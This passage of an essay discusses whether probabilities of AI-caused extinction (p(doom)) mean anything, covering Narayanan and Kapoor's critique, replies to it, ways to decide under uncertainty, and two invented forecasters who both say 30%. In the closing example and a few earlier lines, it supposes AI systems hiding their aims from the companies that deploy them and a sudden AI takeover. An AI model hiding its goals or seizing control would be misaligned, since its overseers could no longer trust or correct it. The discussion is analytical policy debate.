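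A forecaster could justify a probability with similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is close enough to human extinction from AI. She could also use a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

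They argue that a good track record doesn't make these numbers credible, because it gives almost no evidence of how well a forecaster estimates very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows them but never reports less than 1%. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, a contest would need on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely.

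Much of this criticism could have come from within AI safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity, and that people give made-up figures more authority than they deserve. Like Harms, they want forecasters to explain their reasoning. They also prefer forecasts of nearer, checkable events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the internal critics about what to do when the number is unreliable. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that 1% is plausible and is already enough to make AI a top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a real 1% risk of catastrophe would have drastic implications, perhaps including a halt to AI development, and conclude that nobody should claim 1% based on a guess. In their view, people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case.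 Yudkowsky and Harms think the companies building superintelligence are the ones taking an intolerable risk, so they see no reason to let those companies continue while everyone waits for a reliable probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked them why, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high, and how anyone could be confident, as they are, that restricting AI would increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves have a rough scale in mind, since they remark that Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. Hickman (2024), who works in forecasting, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy.

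People who agree that the risk is impossible to quantify can still reach the opposite conclusion. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It concludes that governments should regulate AI as a precaution. This argument still requires some judgement of probability, because it applies only if the danger is meaningful, and the article cites expert opinion to show that it is. Regulation also has bad worst cases, such as tyranny or a less careful country winning the AI race.

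Another reader pointed out that if a large asteroid were heading for Earth and people were certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd. Forecasters can avoid this problem for asteroids by estimating the risk if nobody acts. AI exists only because people build it, so forecasters who try the same approach run into the trouble Christiano had with his "no effort" estimates. The reader concluded that a probabilistic approach to AI risk was useless. A better answer is to estimate the risk under stated policies, because a government can compare two of these estimates without defining a world where nobody does anything.

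#### Deciding without a headline number

The Cosmos Institute essay points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. Institutions can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures they can reverse, set limits on harms they can observe, and wait for milestones before committing more. These methods suit gradual problems well but are less reassuring about a takeover that gives little warning, because institutions would have to act before seeing the harm.

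Officials who do want numbers could use a range to show how much they don't know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes two figures called Belief and Plausibility. Suppose a die has one side that definitely shows a star, two that definitely don't and three that nobody has seen. The Belief in a star is 1/6, because one side is known to show it, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could. An official given this range would know that looking at the hidden sides could help, which she couldn't tell from the midpoint, 5/12, alone.

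Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cyberdefences for hospitals and power grids. These measures would be worth having at almost any p(doom), and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome every defence would still welcome them, but wouldn't think they were enough.

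The remaining disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is that it expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and overcome the limits their argument relies on. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now call AI transformative and take the prospect of self-improvement seriously. But they see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks such as original research, and they plan to keep testing AI on the open-ended ones. Unlike a comparison of p(doom) figures, progress on those tests could change both sides' minds.

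Both sides already agree on some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan mention transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research. A legislator could support those measures without first deciding who is right about extinction.

### Two people who say 30%

Karim and Lena, who are invented, both give 30% as their p(doom). When someone asks them to fill in the details, they turn out to have little in common:

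| | Karim | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe caused by AI or by people using it |
| Date | By 2045 | By 2100 |
| Assumed action | 40% without a US–Chinese treaty to control AI, 10% with one | 27.5% without the treaty, 35% with one |
| Range | 20 to 45%, depending on the day | 10 to 50%, depending on what further research shows |
| Main route | AI systems hide their aims while companies hand over more and more work to them | A small group uses AI to take power permanently, which accounts for 20 of her 30 points |
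| What would change their mind | Independent testers can reliably detect hidden aims by 2030. He gives this a 25% chance and would go down to 12%, or up to 36% if it doesn't happen | The major powers pass effective laws by 2030 against any small group commanding powerful AI. She gives this a 20% chance and would go down to 18%, or up to 33% if it doesn't happen |

Both give the treaty a one in three chance, so their totals are consistent:

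Karim: 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%

Lena: 2/3 × 27.5% + 1/3 × 35% = 30%

Their answers about future evidence also average to 30%. For Karim that is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 36%, and for Lena it is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 33%.

Lena and Karim need to estimate the same event to compare how worried they are. If Lena puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2045 at 4%, she is far less worried about a takeover than Karim is. But her main fear is something Karim's estimate doesn't cover, so she isn't more relaxed about the future in general.

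Suppose a campaign that expects to raise the chance of a treaty by ten percentage points asks them both for money. Assuming the treaty itself would cause the change in risk, Karim thinks the campaign would lower the risk by three points. Lena thinks it would raise the risk by 0.75 points, because the treaty would put the most powerful AI in the hands of two governments. A fundraiser who knew only that both had said 30% would have expected them to react the same way.

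They can also discuss safeguards for the treaty. Karim could ask Lena whether she would support it if other countries' inspectors and courts could stop either government from misusing AI. She could ask him whether those safeguards would delay the treaty until it was too late. When they have time for only one sentence each, Karim might say, "I think there's a 40% chance that AI takes over by 2045 unless governments agree to control it," and Lena might say, "I'm mostly afraid of who will control it."
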